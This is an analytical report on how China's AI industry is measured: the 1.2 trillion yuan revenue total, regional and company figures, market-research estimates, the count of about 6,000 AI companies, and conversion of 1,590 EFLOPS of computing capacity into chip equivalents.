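If the national, Beijing and Shanghai figures all measured the same thing, the other 29 provincial-level regions of mainland China would have shared 285 billion yuan in 2025. That is hard to believe, because they include Guangdong, home to Huawei and Tencent, and Zhejiang, home to Alibaba. Their combined AI industry would also have had to more than double in one year, while Beijing's and Shanghai's grew by 25% to 30%.

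Even if Beijing's AI industry had not grown at all after 2024, the two cities would still have made up about 70% of the national total in 2025.

Beijing's government described the city's 350 billion yuan as half of the country's core AI industry in 2024, which implies a national total of about 700 billion, well below CAICT's. The China Internet Network Information Center gave a similar total of "more than 700 billion" for the same year, so Beijing may have used that estimate. But Shanghai's figure fits even less well with 700 billion than with CAICT's total, because the two cities' industries together would then have been larger than the whole country's.

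Different definitions are the most likely explanation. Shanghai's quarterly figures give some idea of what the city counts. China Daily's *City's economic engine developing rapidly and shows great promise* (2025) reported that the "total industrial value" of Shanghai's AI companies with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan had passed 118 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2025. Four quarters at that level would come to 472 billion, so with some growth the full-year total could plausibly reach 550 billion.

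If Shanghai counts everything these companies sell, its total includes a lot of business that has little to do with AI. CAICT may count only the AI part. The sales threshold lowers the total by leaving out small companies, but they probably add little revenue. Zhejiang's catalogue would produce an even larger gap because it includes whole industries.

Repeated sales along the supply chain could explain why the local figures exceed the national one only if CAICT removed such sales and the cities did not. Otherwise, they inflate local and national revenue in the same way. If a Shanghai chipmaker sells to a Beijing cloud company, which then sells services to its own customers, both sales count toward the cities' totals and the national total.

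A different kind of double counting could have that effect. If a company is based in Beijing and has a large subsidiary in Shanghai, Beijing might count the whole group's revenue while Shanghai counts the subsidiary's. The same sale would then appear in both cities' totals but only once in a correct national total. Neither city has published enough detail to show how often this happens.

Local officials also have reasons to prefer large numbers. Beijing has a public target for the size of its AI industry, and the city itself will report whether it met that target. Shanghai's economic commission credited the growth of Shanghai's AI industry to the city's policies, which include coupons worth up to 1 million yuan each for startups to spend on computing, models or data. The city also has a 22.5 billion yuan AI fund to justify. None of this is evidence that either government has made up its figures.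 But because there is no binding national standard, officials can choose a broad definition over a narrow one and get a much larger total without reporting anything false.

The regional figures therefore can't confirm or correct the 1.2 trillion yuan, and dividing a city's figure by that total wouldn't give a reliable share. CAICT could provide usable shares by publishing the amounts behind its "more than 80%", since it would have calculated all five regions in the same way.

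## Checking the 1.2 trillion yuan against company accounts and market estimates

Company accounts are a better test of the national total than the cities' figures, because auditors check them and accounting rules define revenue. Their main drawback is that most of the money in Chinese AI passes through companies that also sell many other things and rarely report AI revenue separately.

CAICT has given one clue to how it deals with this. According to Gulf Times, it counted more than 300 listed Chinese companies with AI business and put their "AI-related revenue" at about 70% of the industry's scale. The statement probably dates from July 2025, because China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) gave the same count of 5,100 AI companies that month.

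This supports reading "scale" as revenue, because revenue can only be a share of a total that is also revenue. It also suggests that CAICT counts only the AI part of a company's sales. It could hardly count all sales, since Alibaba and Tencent together take in more than 1.5 trillion yuan a year, which exceeds the national total.

If the 70% refers to 2024, the listed companies had about 636 billion yuan of AI revenue, or an average of 2.1 billion each. The other 270 billion or so would have come from unlisted companies, which at the time included Huawei, ByteDance and most of the specialist model developers. Where a company doesn't publish its AI revenue, CAICT has to estimate it.

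### Model developers

Two specialist developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, have published accounts for 2025. Zhipu's figures are in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its formal English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. MiniMax (2026) reports in dollars. The half-year figures come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

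| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhipu | 312 million yuan | 724 million yuan | 132% | 954 million yuan |
| MiniMax | $30.5 million (derived) | $79.0 million | 159% | $116.6 million |

MiniMax's 2025 revenue was about 569 million yuan at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, which is roughly the 2025 average and the rate used in the rest of this section. The two companies' combined revenue was 1.29 billion yuan, or 1.5% of the 84 billion yuan that CAICT's shares imply for models and frameworks. They grew more slowly than the segment, which CAICT says expanded by 189%. Most of the segment's revenue and growth must therefore have come from other companies.

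Even for companies that work only on AI, how much revenue counts depends on the rule used. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside China, as Reuters also reported. A measure of the Chinese market would exclude those sales, bringing the combined total for MiniMax and Zhipu below 900 million yuan. Zhipu earned 166 million yuan from "enterprise-level agents", systems that use a model to carry out business tasks. If CAICT counts these as applications, Zhipu adds only 559 million yuan to the model segment.

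The volume of model use gives another rough check. CAICT's research report forecast that public-cloud customers would use 2,000 trillion tokens in 2025. At an assumed average price of 2 yuan per million tokens, that would have cost them 4 billion yuan. Many other customers run models on their own equipment, and sales to such customers made up 74% of Zhipu's revenue. If the whole market had the same mix, total model sales would be about 15 billion yuan.

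That is less than a fifth of 84 billion. The price is a guess, but even with the generous allowance for customers' own equipment, it would have to be about 11 yuan per million tokens to reach 84 billion. CAICT is therefore probably counting much more than access to models, such as development platforms and custom projects.

ByteDance's AI revenue is harder to count. According to CAICT's report, ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, was processing 30 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. A full year at that rate would be almost 11,000 trillion tokens, more than five times CAICT's forecast for outside customers of all public clouds. That estimate is too high for the year because use had been growing quickly, but CAICT's forecast also excludes the models that cloud companies run in their own products. An AI feature in one of those products can help ByteDance sell advertising without anyone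 paying for a token. Counting that advertising as AI revenue could greatly increase the total, but counting only model sales would miss much of what the company does with AI.

### Chips, servers and cloud services

The listed AI chip designers make up very little of the foundation segment's roughly 493 billion yuan. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* gives Cambricon's revenue for the first half of 2026 as 5.996 billion yuan, up 108%, which implies 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025. If revenue in the second half of 2025 was between those two amounts, Cambricon's revenue for the year was 5.8 billion to 8.9 billion yuan.

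Moore Threads had revenue of 1.736 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The two companies' combined revenue for 2025 was therefore probably no more than 10.6 billion yuan, or 2.2% of the segment. Including smaller rivals would not raise that share much. MetaX, for example, had revenue of 562 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026.

It makes little difference whether CAICT counts all of these chip designers' revenue or only the AI part. Moore Threads' processors also handle graphics, but removing the company entirely would lower the segment's total by less than 0.4%.

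The choice matters far more for server makers. Shao Yongyu's slides, *中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望* (2026), list Inspur, H3C and Nettrix as makers of AI servers. Inspur's publicly traded server company alone has revenue of more than 100 billion yuan a year. If all of that revenue were counted, it would make up at least a fifth of the foundation segment. If only AI servers were counted, and they were half of the company's sales (a hypothetical share), they would make up about a tenth.

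Much of an AI server's price is the cost of its chips, which may be imported. A server maker that resells Nvidia chips inside its machines reports their price as revenue, although their value was created abroad. The foundation segment can therefore grow quickly without a matching increase in Chinese production.

Cloud companies raise the same question of how much revenue to count, and they also sell to other AI companies. Zhipu's cost of sales rose from 137 million to 428 million yuan in 2025, mainly because it paid more for computing services, and those payments are revenue for its suppliers. Zhipu also spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development, more than four times its revenue, and any of that spent on rented computing would add to the foundation segment too. Investors were paying for most of this, since Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in the year. Some of the segment's growth thus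 comes from capital that AI developers have raised rather than from their sales.

Huawei is the largest gap. It sells AI chips, servers and cloud services, but also phones and telecommunications equipment, and its total revenue is more than 800 billion yuan a year. Huawei would make up about 16% of the foundation segment if a tenth of that revenue came from AI infrastructure, and about 40% if a quarter did. Either share is possible, and choosing one over the other changes the total by more than ten times the combined revenue of Cambricon and Moore Threads.

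The segment's 59% growth is hard to verify, but CAICT's report cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that capital spending by 11 large cloud companies worldwide would rise by 56% in 2025, to $445 billion. The similar rate makes CAICT's figure plausible, though American export controls limited which chips Chinese companies could buy.

### Companies that sell applications

Applications are the largest segment, at about 691 billion yuan, and company accounts are least useful for checking it. SenseTime began in image recognition and now also sells large models. Almost all of its business is AI, so its total revenue is close to its AI revenue. iFlytek is known for speech recognition but also sells classroom equipment and consumer devices. Hikvision mainly makes security cameras, many of which use AI to recognise people, vehicles or events.

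Hikvision's revenue is about 90 billion yuan a year. That would be 13% of the applications segment if CAICT counted all of it, and 1.3% if it counted a tenth. As with phones, the share depends on how much of each product's price CAICT attributes to AI. Hikvision usually doesn't sell the AI functions separately from the camera, so any split is an estimate.

These companies may not belong to the applications segment. One supply-chain chart in Shao's slides lists Hikvision under data collection and SenseTime under data centres, both in the foundation layer. iFlytek appears under both data collection and general-purpose models. CAICT could divide each company's revenue among its segments or assign all of it to one. The choice wouldn't change the national total if CAICT counts each sale once, but it would change the segment sizes and growth rates.

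Zhipu, MiniMax, Cambricon and Moore Threads, the companies with the clearest AI revenue, together accounted for less than 1% of the 1.2 trillion yuan. AI sales by Huawei, Alibaba, Inspur and other large companies could plausibly make up the rest. The accounts are therefore consistent with CAICT's total, but they can't confirm it without a published AI share of revenue for each of these large companies.

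### What market-research companies estimate

Market-research companies avoid some of these problems by estimating what customers spend, but their totals vary widely. The table includes one regional figure because it sets an upper limit for China.

| Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---:|
| CAICT | China's core AI industry | Over 1,200 |
| iiMedia Research | China's AI market | 1,046 |
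| IDC | AI spending across Asia/Pacific, including China and Japan | 727 (derived) |
| GlobalData | AI market revenue in China | 173 |

The closest estimate to CAICT's is in iiMedia Research's *2024-2025年中国人工智能行业发展趋势研究报告*, which put the market at 747 billion yuan in 2024 and forecast 1,045.7 billion for 2025. Both amounts are about 18% below CAICT's unrounded totals, so growth in 2025 is about 40% in both sets of figures. In 2024, however, growth was 41% in iiMedia's estimates and 24% in CAICT's. Because iiMedia's 2025 figure is a forecast, it isn't evidence of what companies earned.

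IDC's estimate of AI spending is much lower. BizTechReports (2026) gives IDC's figures for AI spending across Asia/Pacific as $73 billion in 2024 and $370 billion in 2029, with average growth of 38.4% a year. One year of growth at that rate gives $101 billion for 2025, or 727 billion yuan. That is only about 60% of 1.2 trillion yuan, and China's part must be smaller still because the region also includes Japan.

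IDC's and CAICT's figures can both be right because they cover different things. IDC's *Asia/Pacific AI Spending to Reach $175 Billion by 2028* (2025) counts spending within the region on software, services and hardware designed for AI-driven systems, so it would leave out MiniMax's sales to Americans or Europeans. It probably also leaves out phones with some AI functions, whereas CAICT includes at least part of the revenue from such devices. CAICT may also count sales between AI companies that a measure of customer spending would leave out.

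IDC's estimates have also changed a lot. Its 2025 release forecast spending of $175 billion in 2028, after average growth of 33.6% a year from 2023, which implies about $73 billion for 2025. The figures it published a year later imply $101 billion for 2025, or 38% more. Both amounts are approximate because actual growth varies from year to year, but a revision this large is a reason not to treat any single estimate as definitive.

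GlobalData's figure is the lowest. Verdict's *US AI revenue in 2025 nearly double closest competitor* (2025) reports GlobalData's forecast that the Chinese AI market would generate $24 billion in revenue in 2025. That is 173 billion yuan, about one-seventh of CAICT's total and about a third of its foundation segment, so GlobalData must be using a much narrower definition.

Other companies also rely heavily on judgement. iResearch, another Chinese market-research company, lists expert interviews, desk research and case studies among its methods in *2024年中国人工智能产业研究报告* (2025). These methods can produce a sensible estimate, but two teams using them could easily reach different totals.

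Forecasters agree somewhat more closely on growth. In January 2026 CCID cited three research companies, which predicted average annual growth in China's AI market of 31%, 42% and 47% over periods of five to ten years from 2025. CAICT's growth figure of 40% for 2025 is within that range. These rates don't help to establish the size of the market, because two companies can predict the same growth from very different starting figures.

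### Where China's 10.6% world share comes from

A separate set of figures gives the United States 18.5% of the global AI market, China 10.6%, Britain 6%, Germany 5.4% and Japan 4.1%. These figures appear in *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026), an article for the business news service Yicai about a CAICT report.

The article doesn't give the year of the shares or the size of the world market behind them. It credits the data company Statista for a forecast that the market will pass $1 trillion by 2029 or 2030, so the shares may also come from Statista. A white paper on the sector by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2026) cites Statista's estimate of $244.2 billion for the world AI market in 2025. China's 10.6% of that would be $25.9 billion, and America's 18.5% would be $45.2 billion.

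These amounts are close to GlobalData's $24 billion and $41 billion. The ratio between the two countries is also nearly the same, at 1.75 in the shares and 1.71 in GlobalData's figures. The shares therefore probably come from a commercial estimate with a similarly narrow scope, but the match isn't close enough to identify which one. Because their original source is unknown, it is safer to say "reported by CAICT" than "calculated by CAICT".

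The shares can't come from CAICT's own total for China. If 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $167 billion, were 10.6% of the world market, that market would be worth almost $1.6 trillion. That is more than six times Statista's estimate and twice the $757.6 billion that CCID cites from Precedence Research, one of the higher estimates for 2025.

The size of the world market is as uncertain as China's. iiMedia expected China to have 20.9% of it in 2025, almost double the 10.6% in the CAICT report. iiMedia's figures imply a world total of about 5 trillion yuan, or $695 billion. Each share depends on the world total used to calculate it, so multiplying 10.6% by a different company's world estimate, or comparing it with iiMedia's 20.9%, is not a reliable way to judge China's position.

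### The digital industry and GDP

A more useful comparison is with the digital industry's revenue of about 38.3 trillion yuan, which Zhang announced at the same press conference. The AI industry's 1.2 trillion yuan is 3.1% of that, or 3.3% if the unrounded amount is about 1.275 trillion. Both totals are preliminary, and the AI figure is probably also revenue. The percentage is approximate because some AI applications, such as functions in cars, may fall outside the ministry's definition of the digital industry.

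AI accounts for a larger share of the digital industry's growth. Zhang says in *2025年工业和信息化发展成效显著* that digital revenue had risen by about 39.5% since 2020, which works out to an average of 2.2 trillion yuan a year. By CAICT's figures, the AI industry grew by about 367 billion yuan in 2025, roughly a sixth of that average. Its share of the actual increase in 2025 could be higher or lower.

Dividing the AI figure by GDP is less informative, because the result, 0.86%, compares what is probably revenue with a measure of value added. This can cause a large error. The digital industry's revenue of 38.3 trillion yuan equals 27% of China's GDP, but the National Data Administration puts the value added of core digital industries at just over 10.5% of GDP, according to Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026). That is about 14.7 trillion yuan, or 38% of the revenue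 figure. The two categories may not match exactly, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

If AI companies had the same ratio of value added to revenue as the average digital company, their 1.2 trillion yuan would include about 460 billion yuan of value added, or 0.33% of GDP. This is an illustration, since AI companies may buy more or less from others, but 0.33% is still a better guess than 0.86%. Xinhua's article gives the digital economy's share of GDP and the AI industry's 1.2 trillion yuan in consecutive sentences, so readers could easily assume both measure value added.

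### American AI revenue

Comparisons with the United States need the same year and a similar definition of the market for both countries. GlobalData's forecasts for 2025 meet both conditions. They put the American market at $41 billion, 1.7 times the Chinese market's $24 billion.

Replacing GlobalData's Chinese figure with CAICT's $167 billion would reverse the result, making China's AI industry appear four times as large as the American market only because CAICT counts much more. GlobalData evidently leaves out most AI hardware, since Nvidia alone had revenue of more than $200 billion in its financial year to January 2026, mostly from AI chips and systems.

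Nvidia's revenue can also be roughly compared with CAICT's total, because CAICT includes chips and counts what companies sell, and the periods differ by only a month. Nvidia alone had more revenue than CAICT's estimate for China's whole core AI industry, and an American total would also include cloud providers, model developers and software companies. Nvidia sells worldwide, so this compares the two countries' suppliers, not their domestic markets. A precise ratio would require applying CAICT's definition to American companies, including its unpublished rules for deciding which part of their revenue comes from AI.

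## How the 6,000 companies are counted

The number of AI companies depends on the definition even more than the revenue total does. Adding a thousand tiny software firms would barely change the industry's revenue but would raise the company count by a sixth. Most published counts come from CAICT, and nearly all of them are minimums.

| Date of count | AI companies in China | World total | China's share | Source |
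|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| July 2025 | Over 5,100 | Over 35,000 | 14.6% (derived) | CAICT |
| September 2025 | Over 5,300 | 35,300 (derived) | 15% | CAICT, October 2025 |
| September 2025 | 6,003 | 37,664 | 15.9% | CAICT, in a press report of April 2026 |
| End of 2025 | Over 6,000 | Not given | Not given | CAICT, January 2026 |
| End of 2025 or March 2026 | Over 6,200 | Not given | Not given | MIIT |
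| June 2026 | Over 6,600 | 44,000 (derived) | 15% | CAICT, August 2026 |

The figure of 6,200 has two possible dates. Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) reported it from Li Lecheng's remarks on 5 March, which suggests a count made around then. But Ma and Yin's *Nation's AI-related tech continues to burgeon* (2026) attributes the same figure to the ministry for 2025. Zhang's "more than 6,000" fits either date.

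In December 2026, Wei Wei gave the figure as "more than 6,600", the same as in June. This was probably the June count repeated, so it doesn't show that growth had stopped.

### Two figures for September 2025

Two of the counts are for the same month but differ by about 700 companies, or 13%. CAICT seems to have published both without explaining the difference. Xinhua credited the lower count to CAICT, although CCID credited it to MIIT, and Tong found the higher one in a CAICT report.

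The most likely reason is that CAICT revised its list. Xinhua had published the lower figure by 6 October 2025, less than a week after September ended, while Tong's article appeared the following April. In those six months CAICT could have found companies that already existed in September but were missing from its first count. The world total also rose, from about 35,300 to 37,664. The count outside China grew by only about 5%, so a revision would have added proportionally more Chinese companies than foreign ones, although rounding makes the 5% very approximate.

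The two counts could also come from different teams at CAICT. The report Tong describes covers data centres and the digital economy as well as AI, and may use a different company database. A dating error is less likely, because Tong also gives AI funding for the nine months to 30 September, which fits a report with data up to that date.

The calculated growth rate depends heavily on which September figure is used. If there were 5,300 companies in September, the rise to more than 6,000 at the end of the year was at least 11% in three months. If there were 6,003, there could have been almost no increase. But a rise from 5,100 in July to 6,003 in September would be 18% in two months, which is too fast to come mainly from new companies.

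Growth rates that start before the apparent revision and end after it are therefore best avoided. The increase from 5,100 in July 2025 to 6,600 in June 2026 is 29%, but some of that probably comes from a longer list. Starting from 6,003 gives 10% in nine months, or about 13% a year. CAICT put the industry's revenue growth at 40% in 2025, so by this measure the number of companies was growing much more slowly than their revenue.

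The count rose from 6,003 to 6,600 in nine months, or about 66 companies a month. At that rate it would have reached 6,200 at the end of December, which supports Ma and Yin's date for that figure. This is weak evidence, since both 6,200 and 6,600 are rounded down, but it suggests the count at the end of 2025 was between 6,000 and 6,300.

### What makes a company an AI company

CAICT does not appear to have published its rule for deciding which companies to count. Its January 2026 research report describes the 6,000 companies as forming a complete industry, from foundations through models and frameworks to applications. The count therefore seems to include chipmakers and application companies as well as model developers. This description leaves unclear whether CAICT would count a furniture maker that sells a voice-controlled lamp, or a bank's software subsidiary.

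The institute's draft standard for identifying AI companies (人工智能企业认定方法) is meant to settle such cases. It and the boundary standard appear next to each other in MIIT's list of proposed standards, with the same four drafting organisations, 12-month schedule and voluntary status. China Daily reported in July 2025 that the authorities had formally approved work on standards for measuring the industry. A year later, Xinhua did not report that either standard was in force.

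The two standards deal with different problems. The boundary standard concerns which activities belong to the AI industry, while the other has to decide how much of such an activity makes a whole company an AI company. There are several ways to do this, and each would produce a different list:

- A minimum share of revenue from AI would favour specialists such as Zhipu. It could leave out Alibaba or Huawei, which have large AI businesses but earn most of their money elsewhere.
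- A minimum amount of AI revenue would bring those large companies back in, but would leave out startups that are still developing their first product.
- A test based on products, patents or research staff would include such startups. It could also include manufacturers that use AI only in their own factories.

The standard would also need a rule for corporate groups. A group with ten registered subsidiaries that work on AI could count as one company or as ten. The choice would not affect the group's sales to outside customers, but it could change the national count considerably.

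The Chinese word 认定 in the title can mean "identifying" or official recognition, as in the certification of high-tech enterprises, which pay a lower rate of corporate income tax. If local governments used the AI standard to award subsidies, companies would have a reason to qualify, and the count could rise without any new AI work. Nothing in MIIT's list suggests that the ministry plans this, but such labels are commonly used this way.

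As with the revenue total, CAICT would have to recount earlier years under a new standard. To calculate China's share of the world total, it would also have to apply that standard to tens of thousands of foreign companies.

### China's share of the world's AI companies

Tong gives the most precise international comparison, for September 2025. China had 6,003 of the world's 37,664 AI companies (15.9%). The United States had 13,725 (36.4%), 2.3 times as many as China. Britain, India and Canada came next.

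For June 2026, Xu gives China's count as more than 6,600 and its share as 15%. Dividing one by the other gives the world total:

6,600 ÷ 0.15 = 44,000

If CAICT rounded the share to the nearest whole number, it was between 14.5% and 15.5%, and the world total was roughly 42,600 to 45,500 companies. China's share would then have fallen by at least 0.4 percentage points since September, because its count rose by about 10% while the world total grew by 13% or more.

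The fall disappears if CAICT rounded down. Its wording, 占比达15%, means that the share "reached" 15%, so it could have been 15.9%. In that case the world total was about 41,500. The July 2025 figures suggest rounding to the nearest percent, since 5,100 out of 35,000 is 14.6%, which APP's *Number of Chinese large models exceeds 1,500, ranking first worldwide* (2025) gives as "about 15%". But both counts are minimums too, so they don't establish how CAICT rounded.

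China's share was therefore flat or slightly lower. One percentage point of the world total of 44,000 is 440 companies, about three-quarters of the increase in China's count between September and June, so shares rounded to whole percentages are too coarse to detect a change of this size. They do show that China's count did not grow exceptionally fast, because a steady share means the rest of the world's count grew at about the same rate.

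Older world totals don't form a consistent series with these. Caixin's *U.S. and China Lead the World in Championing AI* (2023) reported on a study that counted 36,000 AI companies worldwide in June 2023, about a thousand more than CAICT's minimum for July 2025. The number of companies is unlikely to have fallen during two years of heavy investment in AI, so the two counts probably used different lists or definitions.

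For 2023, Caixin gives the United States 13,000 companies and a share of 33.6%, but 13,000 out of 36,000 is 36.1%. A share of 33.6% would be about 12,100 companies. The article puts the two countries' combined share at nearly half, so China had at most 14% of the total if the American company count is right, or 16% if the American percentage is right. Both limits are close to China's share in 2025.

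The lists may also cover some countries better than others. CAICT is well placed to find small Chinese companies, but it probably depends on foreign or commercial databases for the other 31,661. English is widely used in business in four of the top five countries. Those countries may rank high because they have many AI companies, but a database that covers English-language sources best would also produce this pattern. A small AI company in Brazil or Vietnam could easily be missing.

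Company shares also can't be meaningfully combined with the market shares in Tong's article, which probably come from a separate, narrower estimate. Dividing market share by company share would make the average Chinese AI company appear about 30% larger than the average American one.

### Other ways of counting

China's position can change completely with a different unit or selection rule. The first three rows below come from one China Daily article, which cites CAICT for the companies and the highly valued startups. The last row comes from Liu (2026), *《全球人工智能企业科技创新指数报告2026》发布*.

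| What is counted | World total | China | China's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI companies, July 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 5,100 | 15% |
| AI unicorns, July 2025 | Over 271 | 71 | 26% |
| Large models released by July 2025 | 3,755 | 1,509 | 40% |
| Companies in an AI innovation index, March 2026 | 100 | 51 | 51% |

China's share of unicorns, which are startups valued at more than $1 billion, is higher than its share of all companies. This suggests that a relatively high proportion of its companies are large startups. But a valuation reflects what investors are willing to pay, and successful companies stop counting as unicorns when they go public, as Zhipu and MiniMax did in early 2026.

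The model count measures releases. One company can release many models, including several sizes of the same one, and a minor model for a single industry counts as much as a leading general-purpose one. China's 40% share is evidence of a great deal of activity, but it doesn't mean China had 40% of the world's model developers.

Liu's figures come from the Chinese research institute Bayuegua, which scored companies on 20 indicators covering inventions, business performance and international reach. Its index of 100 companies includes 51 Chinese and 37 American ones, reversing the order in CAICT's count. Bayuegua drew heavily on patent data, which helps Chinese companies because China leads the world in AI patents. A selection based on revenue or on the performance of AI models could produce a very different list. Because the index has a fixed size, it doesn't measure how many AI companies either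 country has.

Within China, counting only AI companies with the state's "little giant" label gives a much smaller number. MIIT awards the label to small and medium-sized companies that specialise in a narrow field and meet its standards for innovation. CCID reported more than 400 such AI companies in September 2025, or about 7.5% of the 5,300. Companies have to apply for the label, and large ones such as Huawei are not eligible, so the 400 are promising smaller suppliers rather than China's 400 best AI companies.

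A keyword search of the business register, by contrast, would return far more than 6,000 companies. Chinese companies register a description of their business, which can include activities they only plan to start. A company that lists "AI software development" will therefore appear in the search even if it has never sold any AI software. The register alone doesn't show which companies do serious AI work.

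Zhu and colleagues reduce this problem by having government departments check the companies that match their keywords. But the departments don't check companies in the industries that the method includes in full, so the count can still be too high there. The method is narrower than CAICT's in one respect, because for now it leaves out the wider use of AI in other industries. The paper gives no national total to compare with the 6,000.

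Stanford University's annual AI Index counts the companies newly funded by private investors each year, whereas CAICT's figure covers all the companies that exist at one time. The Stanford count would leave out a new AI subsidiary of Alibaba or Tencent. It can also miss companies with other sources of money, such as DeepSeek, which the hedge fund High-Flyer financed in its early years. A low Chinese number in the Stanford count can therefore reflect weak venture capital investment as well as a shortage of new companies.

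China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, keeps a register of generative AI services that companies offer to the public. The number of registered services can't be used to check the figure of 6,000 companies, because one company can register several services, and a company that sells only AI chips or factory inspection systems has no reason to register any.

### Size, survival and frontier models

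Dividing 1.2 trillion yuan by 6,000 companies gives an average of 200 million yuan each, but few companies are likely to be close to that. If CAICT's 70% revenue share for listed companies applies to 2024, the 300 or so listed companies averaged 2.1 billion yuan of AI revenue each, while the other 4,800 or so averaged about 56 million. Even the lower average overstates the revenue of a typical unlisted company, because that group included Huawei and ByteDance.

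The number of companies can also grow faster than their revenue, so the count alone can make the industry look healthier than it is. In the region that Zhu and colleagues studied, the number of core AI companies rose by 14.7% in 2024 and their revenue by 11.6%, so revenue per company fell by almost 3%. Total profit also fell, and the companies that provide computing power made a loss overall.

CAICT's totals don't show how many companies survive. An increase of 600 could mean that 600 companies opened and none closed, or that 1,600 opened and 1,000 closed. It could also include older companies that had recently moved into AI or that CAICT had previously missed. CAICT does not appear to have published separate figures for openings, closures and reclassified companies. It is also unclear how quickly it removes companies that remain registered but have stopped working on AI.

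The count is an especially poor guide to China's strength in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. CAICT's research report lists nine examples of leading language models at the end of 2025, and five are Chinese: DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Their five developers make up less than 0.1% of the 6,000 companies.

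According to the same report, the number of companies building base models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, is falling, and the number still active and releasing new versions has already fallen "significantly" (显著). CAICT gives no figure for this decline and doesn't limit the claim to China.

The number of AI companies can rise even as the number of model developers falls. Training a leading model is very expensive, but DeepSeek and Alibaba let other companies download many of their models and build on them. A startup can therefore sell an AI product without training its own base model. It may still count as one company in CAICT's total, just as DeepSeek does.

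## Converting 1,590 EFLOPS into chips and testing its growth

The computing figure is easier to check than the other two because it has a physical unit. Dividing 1,590 EFLOPS by a chip's rated speed gives the equivalent number of chips, as long as both figures use the same number format.

MIIT's 1,590 EFLOPS is an FP16 figure. The National Data Administration's full report on China's digital development in 2025, published on 8 June 2026, gives intelligent computing capacity at the end of 2025 as 1.59 million PFLOPS (FP16), according to Xinhua. That is the same amount, with the format and date that Zhang left out in January. Both figures probably come from the same measurement, because the administration's report also includes MIIT's count of 42 large clusters.

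The administration's previous report, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), instead measured all computing power in FP32, a 32-bit format, and gave 280 EFLOPS for 2024. Much of the apparent one-year growth from 280 to 1,590, nearly sixfold, comes from the change in format, since Nvidia rates its H100 chip at 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary FP32 arithmetic and 989 trillion in FP16.

### From EFLOPS to chips

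Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, and it has become a common yardstick for AI computing. The 989 trillion is for its fastest version. The conversion is a single division:

1,590 × 10^18 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.61 million chips

China's intelligent computing capacity at the end of 2025 was therefore about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. This isn't a count of real H100s, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China in 2022.

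Nvidia later designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with the American rules. Its FP16 rating is 148 trillion operations per second, so reaching the same total would take 10.7 million of them.

The rating of Huawei's Ascend 910C can be estimated from the speed of a larger system that uses it. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) lists the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD at 300 PFLOPS. That system contains 384 Ascend 910Cs, so each chip performs about 781 trillion operations per second. The result is approximate because 300 is a round number.

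| Chip and rating used | FP16 operations per second (trillion) | Chips needed for 1,590 EFLOPS (million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100, sparse | 1,979 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia H100, dense | 989 | 1.61 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 781 | 2.04 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 10.7 |

The first two rows are for the same chip. Nvidia's ordinary rating, called "dense", assumes that the chip processes every number. Nvidia also publishes a "sparse" rating, which assumes that two of every four numbers in part of the calculation are zero, so the chip can skip them. The sparse rating is twice as high, but developers have to prepare a model specially to get the extra speed, and most don't.

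Neither MIIT nor the National Data Administration appears to have said whether the official total uses sparse or dense ratings. If data centres reported sparse speeds, the total would represent only 0.8 million H100s. If half came from each type of rating, it would represent 1.2 million. The usual figure of 1.6 million assumes dense ratings throughout, an assumption worth stating when quoting it.

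### What rated speed leaves out

Two sets of chips with the same total rating can differ greatly in what they can do, partly because of their memory. To generate text, a chip has to read much of the model from memory for every new token, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed.

An H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 3.35 for an H100 and 3.2 for an Ascend 910C. A stock of 10.7 million H20s would therefore have about eight times the combined memory speed of 1.6 million H100s, although both would count as 1,590 EFLOPS. The H20s could be far more useful for answering users' questions than their rating suggests.

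Training a large model is different, because thousands of chips have to work on one task and constantly exchange results. Slow connections leave them waiting for one another, and using many weak chips in place of a few strong ones makes this worse. IDC's *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025) notes that breakdowns also become more likely as a cluster grows.

Chinese manufacturers have responded with "supernodes", which link many chips closely enough to work like one computer. According to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), almost every major computing vendor showed one at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Huawei's supernode linked 1,024 Ascend chips. Better connections can make the same chips more useful for training without changing the national EFLOPS total.

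The effect of software is harder to measure. Most AI developers have long written programs for Nvidia's CUDA software, and moving them to Huawei's chips takes work. Until developers tune a program for the new chip, it may run well below the chip's rated speed. China also has many competing chip designs, each with its own tools. Industry experts quoted in Economic Information Daily's *智能体发展重塑算力需求格局* (2026) listed fragmented ecosystems among the structural problems of Chinese AI computing.

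The chips are also spread over many sites. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that a national platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个，规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) puts the capacity the platform could monitor in December 2025 at 857,000 PFLOPS. That averages about 760 PFLOPS per facility, or fewer than 800 H100 equivalents.

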